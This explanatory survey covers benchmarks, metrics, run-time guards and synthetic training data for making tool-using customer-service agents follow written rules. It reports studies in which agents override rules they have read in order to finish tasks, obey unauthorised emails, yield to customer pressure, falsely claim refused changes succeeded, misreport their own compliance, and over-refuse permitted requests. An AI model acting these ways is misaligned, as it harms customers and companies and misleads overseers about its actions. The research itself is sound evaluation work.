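# Training AI Agents to Follow Operating Rules in Multi-Turn Tool Use

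## What is an operating policy, and how is an agent's adherence measured?

A customer service AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads their results. A company connects the model to its booking or order system and lets customers chat with it. Some tools only read records, for instance to look up a reservation. Others make write calls, which change a record, for instance to cancel a ticket, issue a refund or edit an address. The agent also receives an operating policy, the written rules it must follow in that deployment. The whole policy usually sits in the model's prompt, before the conversation.

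Software could enforce many of these rules itself, and sometimes it does. In the simulated airline used in much of the research in this area, the booking tool returns an error if the agent enters a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The cancellation tool, however, doesn't check eligibility, so it will cancel a reservation even when the rules forbid it. The airline's rule document warns twice that the booking system leaves such checks to the agent. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) studies this gap between what the rules require and what the tools enforce.

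Conversation also makes a policy harder to follow. Customers reveal a request over several turns, leave out a deciding detail, change their minds, and sometimes misstate the facts. The agent has to work out which rules apply while it is still collecting information. It also has to follow a rule such as "ask before changing anything" each time it makes a change.

A hypothetical airline's agent has three tools: one reads a reservation, one cancels it and one pays a refund. Its operating policy has three rules.

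1. Cancel a reservation only within 24 hours of booking, or if the customer bought insurance.
2. Obtain the customer's explicit confirmation before any write call.
3. Refund only to the original payment method.

Two customers each ask to cancel a ticket "booked this morning". Ana did book this morning, without insurance, and paid by credit card. The agent must grant her request. It must look up the reservation, tell her what it will cancel and where the refund will go, wait for her to confirm, and then cancel the ticket and refund her card. Ben actually booked nine days ago, also without insurance, and when the agent doesn't immediately agree, he offers to accept the refund as a gift card. The agent must refuse. It can't tell the two cases apart from the opening messages, so it has to check the reservation records.

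A trajectory is the full record of such an episode, including every message, tool call and tool result. A violation is an action in the trajectory that the operating policy forbids, or a required step that the agent left out, even if the customer got the right result.

### How τ-bench and τ²-bench work

The standard test beds come from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two businesses, a shop with 1,000 orders and an airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Each has a database, tools written as Python functions, a rule document and a list of tasks (115 for the shop and 50 for the airline). The airline's rules resemble the invented ones but have more branches. Anyone may cancel within 24 hours or if the airline cancelled the flight. After that, business-class passengers may always cancel, but economy passengers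 may cancel only if they have insurance and their reason is covered. The free baggage allowance depends on both membership tier and cabin.

A second language model plays the customer. This simulated user follows an instruction that gives it an identity, a goal and some preferences, and that the agent never sees. For example, one shopper wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions, or, if only one of these is possible, to do whichever saves more money. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one outcome was possible under the rules. To do this, they ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on the task, read the trajectory, rewrote anything ambiguous, and repeated the process until they found no more ambiguity.

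That uniqueness makes automatic scoring possible. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final contents of the database with the one correct result for that task. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as a refund amount. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The agent can choose its own phrasing and look up any number of records, since neither changes the database. In the invented airline, the correct result for Ana's task is a cancelled ticket and a credited card, and for Ben's it is an unchanged database.

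Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom company where the customer has tools too. The agent can enable roaming on a line, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the phone, so the agent must diagnose the fault and talk the customer through the repair. A program assembles these tasks from small faults, each with its own setup, solution and test. It can produce 2,285 combinations, of which the benchmark uses 114. Telecom success depends on tests of the final state, for instance whether the phone has service. Tasks elsewhere in τ²-bench can also require particular tool calls, or a statement that a language model judges against the conversation. Models scored around 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they held all the tools themselves. (The simulated customers err as well, in 40% of retail conversations and 16% of telecom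 ones by Barres and colleagues' count.)

Tasks like Ana's and tasks like Ben's measure different abilities, and the mix varies widely between domains. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) sorted the τ²-bench tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must act, and ran GPT 5.4 four times on each task. The last two columns below give its average success rate and the share of tasks on which it succeeded all four times.

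| Domain | Correct response | Tasks | Average success | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Refuse | 24 | 86.5% | 75.0% |
| Airline | Act | 26 | 43.3% | 19.2% |
| Retail | Refuse | 7 | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Retail | Act | 107 | 79.2% | 57.9% |
| Telecom | Refuse | 43 | 72.1% | 44.2% |
| Telecom | Act | 71 | 18.0% | 4.2% |

The model did better at refusing in all three domains, partly because refusal is easy to score well on. An agent that never made a write call would leave the database in the correct state on nearly half of the airline tasks. A higher overall airline score can therefore come from an agent becoming more reluctant to act, which readers can notice only if they see the two rows separately. Retail, by contrast, has only seven refusal tasks, so each one changes the refusal score by 14 points.

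### Faulty tasks

For a while, the airline answer key was unreliable. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks by hand and found faults in 25. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated user, and eight had database or grading errors. In the other nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's written rules, in five cases over a cancellation that the rules did not allow. An agent that follows the rules fails these nine tasks.

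Kirgis and colleagues then recomputed the scores of 13 models on the sound tasks alone. The average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Those two averages imply a share of about 1.6% for the faulty half, so the models could reliably pass almost none of those tasks. The increase calls for some caution because the team began its search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and dropping low-scoring tasks raises any average. But a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, and the two lists agree on 41 of the 50 tasks.

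Amazon's team published corrected versions, and newer work uses them. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, uses the corrected airline and retail tasks and the original telecom tasks. The latest release, τ³-bench, leaves the telecom tasks unchanged and adds a banking domain and spoken conversations. Airline scores from before and after the corrections are not comparable, and many papers from 2025 and 2026 report scores from before them.

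### One attempt and many

The simplest score is pass@1, the average success rate over single attempts. A company that handles thousands of similar requests also cares whether the agent gets the same kind of case right every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter score for this, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. Pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

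To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes c:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the successful ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all attempts. With three successes in four attempts, the estimate is 3/6, or 50%, for k = 2 and zero for k = 4.

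Small error rates compound quickly. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. The gap between pass@1 and pass^k therefore shows how much of the failure comes from inconsistency rather than from tasks the agent can't solve. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged about 61% on the retail tasks, with a pass^8 of just under 25%. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost always and others rarely.

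Newer models are still inconsistent. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use in simulated software products, reports that Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three tries and 58.8% in all three. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 83.0% and 57.6%.

### Right end state, broken rule

Suppose the agent looks up Ana's reservation, sees that she qualifies, and cancels it without asking her to confirm. The database ends up as it should, so the benchmark records a success, but the agent has broken the second rule. If Ana had only been asking what a cancellation would cost, she would have lost her seat. Yao and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced τ-bench that a run can earn the full reward even if the agent never obtained the required confirmation.

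Most of the rules are of this kind. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the τ²-bench airline document into 43 requirements and classifies 29 of them (67.4%) as procedural, meaning that checking them requires the conversation or earlier lookups, not just the content of a write call. Kang and colleagues put the procedural share at 98% for telecom and close to 100% for retail. The end state is even less useful for checking these rules than the content of the call, because it doesn't record what the agent asked or looked up.

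An agent can also score high by using common sense, with little help from the rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the rule document from the prompt, GPT-4o's score fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks and from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks. GPT-4o is an old model, but the small retail drop is a reason to treat success on retail tasks as weak evidence of rule-following.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to count what an end-state check misses. It looks for runs in which the agent reached the correct end state without looking up the facts that the rules told it to check. In the invented airline, an agent does this if it acts on Ana's statement about when she booked and never opens the reservation. It gets Ana's case right by luck and would get Ben's wrong. To find such runs, the method uses guard code, which a language model writes from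 the rule document as one small program for each write tool. The method runs the matching guard on every write call in a finished trajectory. Whenever the guard needs to read a record, the method searches the earlier part of the trajectory for that read or another that would have supplied the same information. If there is none, the call counts as a near-miss.

They ran six models four times each on the 50 corrected airline tasks. Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs that contained a write call: 17.3% for GPT-5 chat, 14.4% for Kimi-K2.5, 14.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 12.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, and between 8% and 9% for GPT-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-72b. Models with fewer outright violations did not have fewer near-misses. Among write calls, flight changes most often went ahead unchecked, and the check agents skipped most often was whether the new flight was still open for booking. The researchers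 added the tool for that check and one other to the airline, so the rates may partly reflect their version of it, although they accepted a flight search as a substitute. They did not measure whether agents got the customer's confirmation, so their figures would not include the agent that cancels Ana's ticket without asking, and 8% to 17% is probably an underestimate for the full rule document.

Other counts include failed runs. *The Agent Knew* (2026) checks 894 write calls from published τ²-bench airline runs of four models (o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two sizes of GPT-4.1) against the rule document and the state of the database at the time of each call. The rules did not allow 227 of them, about a quarter. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a program to block forbidden calls before they run. The program blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs and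 in 131 of 1,368 retail runs. In the airline runs, 42 of the 93 blocked calls were attempts to cancel ineligible reservations, an error that an end-state comparison would catch. In the retail runs, nearly half of the blocked calls involved a missing check or missing consent, including 27 made without the customer's confirmation. Four in five of the runs with a blocked call still completed the task successfully.

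These totals depend on how researchers read the rules. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4-mini was asked to cancel two reservations. It first upgraded one to business class, which made that reservation eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. The benchmark gave full credit, but *Soteria* counts the upgrade as a forbidden workaround. That judgement is open to doubt, because the 2024 text of the airline rules lets any reservation change cabin and lets business passengers cancel at any time. If the run's end state really matched that of the reference solution, the reference solution presumably included the upgrade too. *Soteria* finds 29 violations by this model over 50 airline tasks, a count that depends on many such judgements.

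Agents with similar success rates can differ in how often they give way to pressure from customers. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 sound airline tasks in which the simulated user pushes for an exception, as Ben does, and had a language model judge whether the agent gave way by granting an undue refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give way.

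All of this work depends on a policy checker, a program that decides from a trajectory whether a call or step breaks a rule, and checkers make mistakes. Rabinovich and colleagues compared theirs with about 400 runs that one of them had labelled by hand. The version with search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all the hand labels. The GPT-5.1-Codex version missed lookups that the agents had made, so it reported near-miss rates of 17% and 20% when the true figure was 7%. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) used a script instead of a model to label 300 released τ-bench runs. The script checked the successful tool calls in each run against new rules they had written, such as a ban on cancelling any reservation, so the labels do not measure how often agents broke the airline's or the shop's actual rules. They dropped two further rules because the wording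 was ambiguous. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, automates more of the process with AgentPex, a tool that extracts the rules from an agent's prompt and then checks whole trajectories against them.

### Three ways to train an agent

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example trajectories. At each point where the example agent wrote a message or called a tool, training makes the model more likely to produce that same message or call. An example for the invented airline would show the agent looking up Ana's reservation, asking her to confirm, and only then canceling it.

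Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of trajectories, making the preferred trajectory in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For example, a pair might be two conversations with Ana that differ only in whether the agent asked before cancelling.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own trajectories, called rollouts, and a reward determines which ones training reinforces. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variant, scores several rollouts of the same task and reinforces those above the group's average. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) trained agents this way on the τ-bench airline tasks, with another language model as the customer. In the paper's simplest setup, a rollout received a reward of 1 if the final database matched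 the target and 0 otherwise. Under that reward, an agent that cancels Ana's ticket without asking scores the same as one that asks first.

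## Why train for adherence instead of relying on prompts and run-time checks?

A company can try to keep its agent within the rules without training it, by putting the operating policy in the prompt. It can also use a second language model or ordinary code to check each tool call before it runs. Both options can be used with a rented model whose weights the company can't change, which is one reason Kang and colleagues give for using run-time checks. Training is worth the expense only if it supplies something that prompts and checks don't.

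### How well current models keep written rules

The best models still fail about half the time when they have to follow long rule documents. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 65 office tasks, each with its own company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The agent receives a short request, such as handling the day's unread emails according to the handbook, along with a folder of files and simulated email, chat and calendar services. There is no customer to talk to. Every task changes the approvers, thresholds or deadlines in its handbook, so an agent that relies on a remembered version will make mistakes. Small programs check 824 criteria across the benchmark, 592 covering what the handbooks require and 232 covering what they forbid. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, about 13 on average.

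In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting did best of 30 model configurations, passing 36.2% of its runs. Most of the other leading models passed fewer than 25%. Newer models score higher in the ranking published alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmarks: Claude Opus 5.5 is at 52.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 47.7%, Grok 4.7 at 44% and Gemini 4 Argon at 36.6%. Gains of that size between model generations make waiting for a better model a real alternative to training, at least for companies that can afford the best ones.

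Many failed runs missed only one criterion. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one failed criterion per run, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9% to about 46%. But the missed criterion was often a control, such as an approval or a mandatory hold, so these failures still mattered. Extra reasoning raised Opus 4.8's score by three points, made no difference to GPT-5.5's and lowered GLM 5.2's by almost three.

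The researchers read the failed runs and found that most fit one of four patterns. Often the agent follows a message it comes across during the work instead of the handbook. One HR handbook let only two named people authorise a dismissal. When a vice-president who was not one of the two ordered a dismissal by email, GPT-5.5 revoked the employee's access and announced the departure in every run the researchers examined. In one of those runs, it had searched for the written authorisation and found none.

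Other agents make the required check and then act against the result. A finance handbook required a manager's approval for items above $5,000, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged a $7,500 item whose approval looked doubtful. Opus looked up the approver's profile, which belonged to the junior analyst who had incurred the expense, but misidentified him in its reasoning as the finance controller and cleared the item. Others skip the check and proceed as if it had passed. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request that relied on a lab result one day out of date, without opening the lab file. Nearly every failed run ended with a confident report that the agent had followed the handbook, so a company can't use such reports to find violations.

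Scores are higher in simulated customer service. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks from nine business areas, with a language model playing the customer. A run succeeds only if it passes every check specified for its task, which may cover the tool calls, their order, the replies and the end state. Success rates ranged from 64.32% for GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 83.60% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

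On 165 of the tasks, the checks include at least one explicit prohibition. Agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs on those tasks but passed every check in only 66.8%, compared with 82.1% on tasks without a prohibition. Of the 876 failed runs on these tasks, 644 broke no prohibition, but the agent left some permitted or required work undone or did it wrongly. The 91.2% may overstate compliance, because the test system showed agents only some of the tools at each turn. As Banerjee and colleagues point out, an agent may avoid a forbidden call because it never had the tool for it.

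### Rules the agent never checks and rules it overrides

An agent that breaks a rule because it never found out that the rule applied needs a habit of looking things up, while one that knew and went ahead anyway needs to give the rule more weight.

On τ²-bench, open-weight agents fail mostly because they don't check the relevant information before acting. *The Agent Knew* reports that they acted against a decision in their context in only 1 of 95 cases. In two thirds of its forbidden cancellations, the model gpt-oss cancelled a reservation it had never read.

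Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, found the opposite in a different setting. They wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent working alone can't both finish the job and keep a rule. For instance, a payment needs two signatures and has only one. The rule appears either in an internal document that the agent reads during the task or in the user's instruction. In half of these runs, the agent's instructions also told it to see the task through, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The average violation rates across 12 open-weight models were as follows.

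| Where the rule appears | Without orders to persist | With orders to persist |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

When these agents were ordered to persist, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in a tool result. A language model classified a sample of these violations and found that the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before 87 of 98. The agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule. Under the same orders, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs, while gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7%.

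The two results are compatible. In τ²-bench, the rules are in the agent's instructions, and refusing a forbidden request completes the task. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the agent finds the rule in a document returned by a tool, following it means leaving the task unfinished, and nobody is available to ask. Moving the same rule into the user's instruction removed most of the violations, which is good evidence that placement matters and that a short rule in the right part of the prompt greatly improves adherence. The violation rates are weak evidence about ordinary customer service, since Lee and colleagues built every rule-bound task around a conflict. They also tested no proprietary models.

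Dividing the work among several models can also cause them to miss a rule. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) gave bank compliance cases to a single agent, to a three-stage pipeline, and to a coordinating agent with subagents. In the last two set-ups, each model sees only a summary written by another model. Li and Wang counted how often the summaries omitted a fact that should trigger a rule, such as a possible match on a sanctions list. With the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, the pipeline lost 9 of 16 such facts and the coordinator set-up lost 22 of 26. With gpt-4.1-mini, the losses were 1 of 30 and 1 of 18. The single agent used no summaries, so it could not lose facts this way.

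When a summary left out a sign of risk, the deciding agent failed to escalate the case, and when it left out a fact that cleared the customer, the agent escalated a case it should have approved. The study shows how dividing work among agents can weaken compliance, but it is weaker evidence of how much, because only 8 of the 596 runs in the main comparison met all its conditions for success. It still implies that training a model to apply every rule perfectly won't prevent a wrong decision if another model has dropped the deciding fact.

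### The prompt, a second model and code compared

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses *SOPBench* (2025) to compare the main alternatives to training. *SOPBench* tests whether agents follow set procedures in customer service. It covers seven settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library, and labels each request as permitted or forbidden under the procedure. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given 40 tasks per setting and worked under one of four conditions: no procedure, the procedure in its prompt, a second model judging every call, or the procedure compiled into code that blocks forbidden calls. The median task took about two seconds without the procedure.

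| Set-up | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Rules compiled into code | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Without the procedure in its prompt, the agent does most of what customers ask, so it handles permitted requests correctly but gets most forbidden ones wrong. Adding the procedure corrects how it handles forbidden requests but causes over-refusal, where the agent declines or escalates requests the operating policy permits. The judge makes over-refusal much worse.

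This happens partly because a procedure permits a request only if it satisfies every condition. Each added condition gives the model another chance to refuse a permitted request by mistake, whereas the same mistake on a forbidden request still leads to a correct refusal. If a model wrongly found each condition unmet 10% of the time, it would approve only 0.9^10, or 35%, of the requests that satisfy ten conditions. Consistent with this, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed 87% of permitted requests when there were few conditions and 18% when there were ten or more. With compiled rules, it never fell below 77%.

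How well prompting works also depends on the model. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt alone blocked 45% of forbidden requests, while the same compiled rules still blocked 98%.

This is close to a best case for code, because *SOPBench* supplies each procedure as a graph of conditions with numeric thresholds, which left Xiao and colleagues little ambiguous prose to interpret. (Two of the three also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software their system builds on.) Kang and colleagues tested code guards from an earlier project, ToolGuard, on the τ²-bench airline domain, where the rules are written in prose. The guards raised GPT 5.4's average success on requests it should refuse from 86.5% to 96.9%. But code can also over-refuse, and success on requests the model should carry out fell from 43.3% to 21.2%, although pass^4 stayed at 19.2%.

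### What code settles and what it leaves open

If a programmer can state a rule exactly, code can enforce it with a certainty that no model offers. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks every proposed call against rules written in Lean, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs, and blocks the call if it can't establish that the rules allow it. On τ²-bench, five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. The design guarantees that result as long as the formal rules match the written ones. When refusals named the broken rule, task success did not differ significantly from success without the guard, and four of the five models did better than with a bare refusal.

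Code also has practical advantages. A company can change a refund limit in one place for every model at once, and can show an auditor exactly what the system will block. Panavas and colleagues found that models often stop following a handbook, so they recommend enforcing hard controls outside the model for now.

Many rules are hard to check this way. A program can compare a payment method with the one on file, but it can't easily decide whether a customer's story amounts to a covered reason for cancelling, or whether "I suppose so" counts as explicit consent. Other rules are exact but need information that the checker doesn't have. Xiao and colleagues compiled 37 τ²-bench rules that can all be decided from the names, arguments and order of the tool calls, and left out rules that depend on facts in the database. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated businesses, checks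 part of the required process with fixed rules and uses a language-model judge for the rest.

Blocking a call also doesn't change the model, so the agent that tried to cancel Ben's ticket will try again with the next customer in his position. After each block, it still has to decide what to do and what to tell the customer, and agents often handle this badly. In the healthcare part of *SOPBench*, compiled rules lowered success from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after a block, even though it had received an explanation and could have done so.

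Refused calls also lead agents to make false statements. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models on ten simulated business systems in which they could read anything but change nothing. In most tasks, the system returned an explicit refusal when a model tried to make a change. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation, defined broadly to include false statements and leaks of sensitive data. The most common violation, found in 290 runs, was a false claim about an action or a record, typically that a refused change had gone through. All 19 models made at least one such claim. The four models with the lowest violation rates, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a violation in 22% to 24% of their answered runs.

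An agent can also have a low violation rate because it does little. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates, yet it completed the task correctly in only 30 of its 123 runs, compared with 88 for GPT-6 Astra.

### A second model as reviewer or guide

A second language model can check the rules that code can't. Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, had a reviewer model read each tool call a GPT-4o agent proposed on τ²-bench and send back objections before the call ran. Policy violations fell from 31% to 18% of the agent's errors. Another error, which the researchers call over-verbalisation, rose from 10% to 27%. They trace it to a reviewer that objected when the agent sent a tool call without accompanying text.

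Those percentages are shares of the failures, and the number of failures changed too. In the best set-up, average success rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. If the error shares come from that set-up, failures caused by violations fell from about 16% to 8% of all runs, while those caused by over-verbalisation rose from about 5% to 12%. The whole gain in average success came from telecom, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%, while airline and retail scores fell slightly.

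Reviewing calls with a model is also slow. PolicyGuard has a language model read the conversation and review the agent's calls against a checklist. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks that need no model at run time, reports that a version of PolicyGuard lengthened simulations by 74% on average.

Kang and colleagues have a different objection to checking calls one at a time: an agent may already have broken a rule before it attempts a write call. In telecom support, for example, the agent may tell the customer to change a phone setting before it has diagnosed the fault. This breaks the required order without any write call, so a guard on write calls would not catch it.

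They put the point formally. Let P be the set of partial trajectories that the agent could still complete within the rules. A first deviation occurs when the trajectory so far, τ, belongs to P and the agent takes an action e such that

$$\tau \in P \quad\text{and}\quad \tau e \notin P.$$

Once a trajectory leaves P, nothing the agent does can bring it back. So even a perfect verifier that can stop any action it inspects can guarantee compliance only if it runs before every possible first deviation. A guard on write calls meets that condition only if every possible first deviation is a write call.

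Their system, PolicyGuide, is meant to cover more of the conversation. GPT 5.4 first turns the rule document into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and asking for consent. During the conversation, a program tracks each request's progress. Before the agent answers each customer message, a verifier model finds the first step still missing and prompts the agent to do it next. The table gives pass^4 for a GPT 5.4 agent.

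| Domain | No safeguard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Almost all of PolicyGuide's advantage over PolicyGuard is in telecom, which has the longest ordered procedures. The retail differences are not statistically significant. Kang and colleagues checked the order of steps on 40 telecom tasks and found that 56.2% of runs with PolicyGuide both succeeded and followed the procedure, compared with 17.5% without a safeguard.

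A further comparison tested whether a clearer prompt would have been enough. The researchers put the graph into the agent's prompt and removed the verifier. GPT 5.4 still didn't follow the procedure reliably, even though the graph was correct. On the 40 telecom test tasks, pass^4 was 32.5%, compared with 67.5% for the full system and 25.0% with neither the graph nor the verifier. On retail, adding the graph to the prompt lowered pass^4 from 57.5% to 35.0%.

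PolicyGuide's verifier adds about $0.40 to the cost of each conversation and can be wrong about whether a step is complete. Kang and colleagues advise against using it as the only control on high-stakes actions.

### What training would have to add

For a rule such as "refund only to the original payment method", training can't improve on code that checks the payment method. The case for training rests on behaviour that a check can't produce. The agent has to look up the deciding fact before it acts, take the steps leading up to a write call in the right order, and keep following a rule it has read when a later message pushes against it. It also has to complete requests that the rules allow and tell the customer when a tool refuses a call. If training achieves this, guards should also need to step in less often, and a company could do without some of the extra model calls.

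Training can cause over-refusal, just as a prompt or a judge can, so a fair test scores permitted and forbidden requests separately. The test also has to include runs without run-time guards, because code that blocks all forbidden calls would hide whether the model had learned to stop making them.

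## Where does the training data come from?

A company's records of past customer conversations rarely make usable data for training an agent on its rules. Chats contain names, addresses and payment details that the company may not be free to reuse. The logs also seldom include copies of the booking system from before and after the conversation. Without these, a program can't check whether the case ended correctly, and a model in training can't replay it and try a different answer. Human staff also break rules. If an employee gave a customer a refund against the rules to calm him down, a model trained to reproduce the log learns to do the same.

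Public text contains little multi-turn tool use, and paying people to write and label examples costs too much, according to *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Developers therefore generate most of the data with language models. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) interprets the technical reports for Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2 as showing that synthetic data is the core of reinforcement learning for agents. It adds that these developers have not released this data or described in detail how they made it.

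### The parts of a training task

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) defines a training task as x = (E, u, c). The environment E consists of the tools, the operating policy and a database in its starting state. The user intention u is the simulated user's hidden instruction, and the checker c passes or fails the finished episode. These three parts are enough for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own rollouts. SFT also needs a trajectory to copy, usually from a stronger model (the teacher).

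These parts have to agree but often don't. Wang and colleagues replayed 2,572 failed runs on a banking benchmark and found tasks that no correct agent could pass. In one group of tasks, the tool for closing an account saved an optional free-text reason in the database. The answer key gave no reason, so an agent that stated any reason failed. During training, a checker with this fault would teach the model to avoid a harmless action.

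### APIGen-MT step by step

Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce built their pipeline on τ-bench's shop and airline, which together have 15 tools for reading data and 13 for writing it. The pipeline determines the correct answer to each task before any conversation takes place.

The pipeline starts with a map of the tools. An arrow runs from one tool to another if the second can use the first one's output and the operating policy allows the two calls together. In the invented airline, arrows run from reading a reservation to cancelling it, and from cancelling it to paying a refund. A random walk along the arrows produces a plausible sequence of calls, such as read, cancel, refund.

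A language model then uses the sampled tools, some of the rules, a few database records and a description of a person to write a task blueprint. The blueprint contains the customer's hidden instruction, the correct actions and any facts the agent must pass on. For Ana's instruction, the model would write that she booked this morning, wants to cancel and wants to know how much she will get back. The correct actions would be to cancel her reservation and refund her credit card. The blueprint mainly specifies write calls, so the agent has some freedom in what it looks up.

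Next, software runs the actions on the simulated database and records what changed. Prabhakar and colleagues translated the operating policies into unit tests, small programs that each pass or fail. In Ana's case, one test would check that the booking is less than 24 hours old or insured, and another that the refund goes to the original card. No test can cover the rule about asking for confirmation at this stage because there is no conversation yet.

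A committee of language models then compares the instruction with the recorded changes and votes on whether the actions fully meet the request. If a blueprint fails the tests or the vote, the model that wrote it receives the reasons and can revise it up to three times for the shop and five for the airline. This loop raised the share of usable blueprints from 28% to 70%.

The pipeline then simulates the conversation. One model plays Ana, following the instruction without knowing which tools exist, and GPT-4o plays the agent. The pipeline makes up to three attempts at each task and keeps those that reach the correct end state and give the customer the expected facts. About two thirds of the simulations succeeded, and trajectories averaged seven tool calls and six customer turns.

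The Salesforce team released 5,000 of these trajectories and fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, mixing in older tool-use data. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 56.2% over τ-bench's two domains, compared with 38.2% for the same-size Llama model without this training. On airline tasks alone, the two models scored 45.2% and 26.0%. The trained model's average was strong for 2025, when GPT-4o averaged 52.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an optimised prompt averaged 69.8%. It slightly outscored GPT-4o, which had acted as the agent in its training examples, possibly because filtering left only GPT-4o's successes in the data.

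The last filter misses the same rule violations as the benchmark, so if GPT-4o cancels Ana's ticket without asking her, the trajectory still becomes a training example.

### Starting from the answer

A blueprint's correctness still depends partly on language models' judgments. *CoVe* (Chen, Gong et al., 2026) reduces that dependence by having a program draw each task's goals, called constraints, directly from database records. A constraint might be to cancel a particular order or return a particular item. The program then replaces exact identifiers with descriptions a customer would give, such as "the order with a blue shirt and a pair of leather shoes", after checking that only one order fits. The simulated user receives these descriptions, while a rule-based checker keeps the exact identifiers. After the conversation, the checker accepts any series of tool calls that meets the constraints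 and lowers the score for actions that serve none of them. Only conversations with perfect scores enter the SFT data.

Fine-tuning on 12,000 such trajectories raised Qwen3-4B's average success rate on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks from 32.6% to 51.2%. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on other datasets, including Simia, in which a language model simulates the tools as well as the customer.

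| Training data | Airline | Retail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 40.1% | 32.6% |
| Simia, 5,000 trajectories | 33.0% | 46.3% | 39.7% |
| Simia, 90,000 | 42.0% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| APIGen-MT, 5,000 | 34.0% | 49.3% | 41.7% |
| CoVe, 5,000 | 38.8% | 50.5% | 44.7% |
| CoVe, 12,000 | 43.0% | 59.4% | 51.2% |

At equal size, CoVe beats APIGen-MT by three points, which is some evidence that exact checking helps. But the two datasets also had different teacher models (Qwen3-235B for CoVe and GPT-4o for APIGen-MT), which may explain part of the gap.

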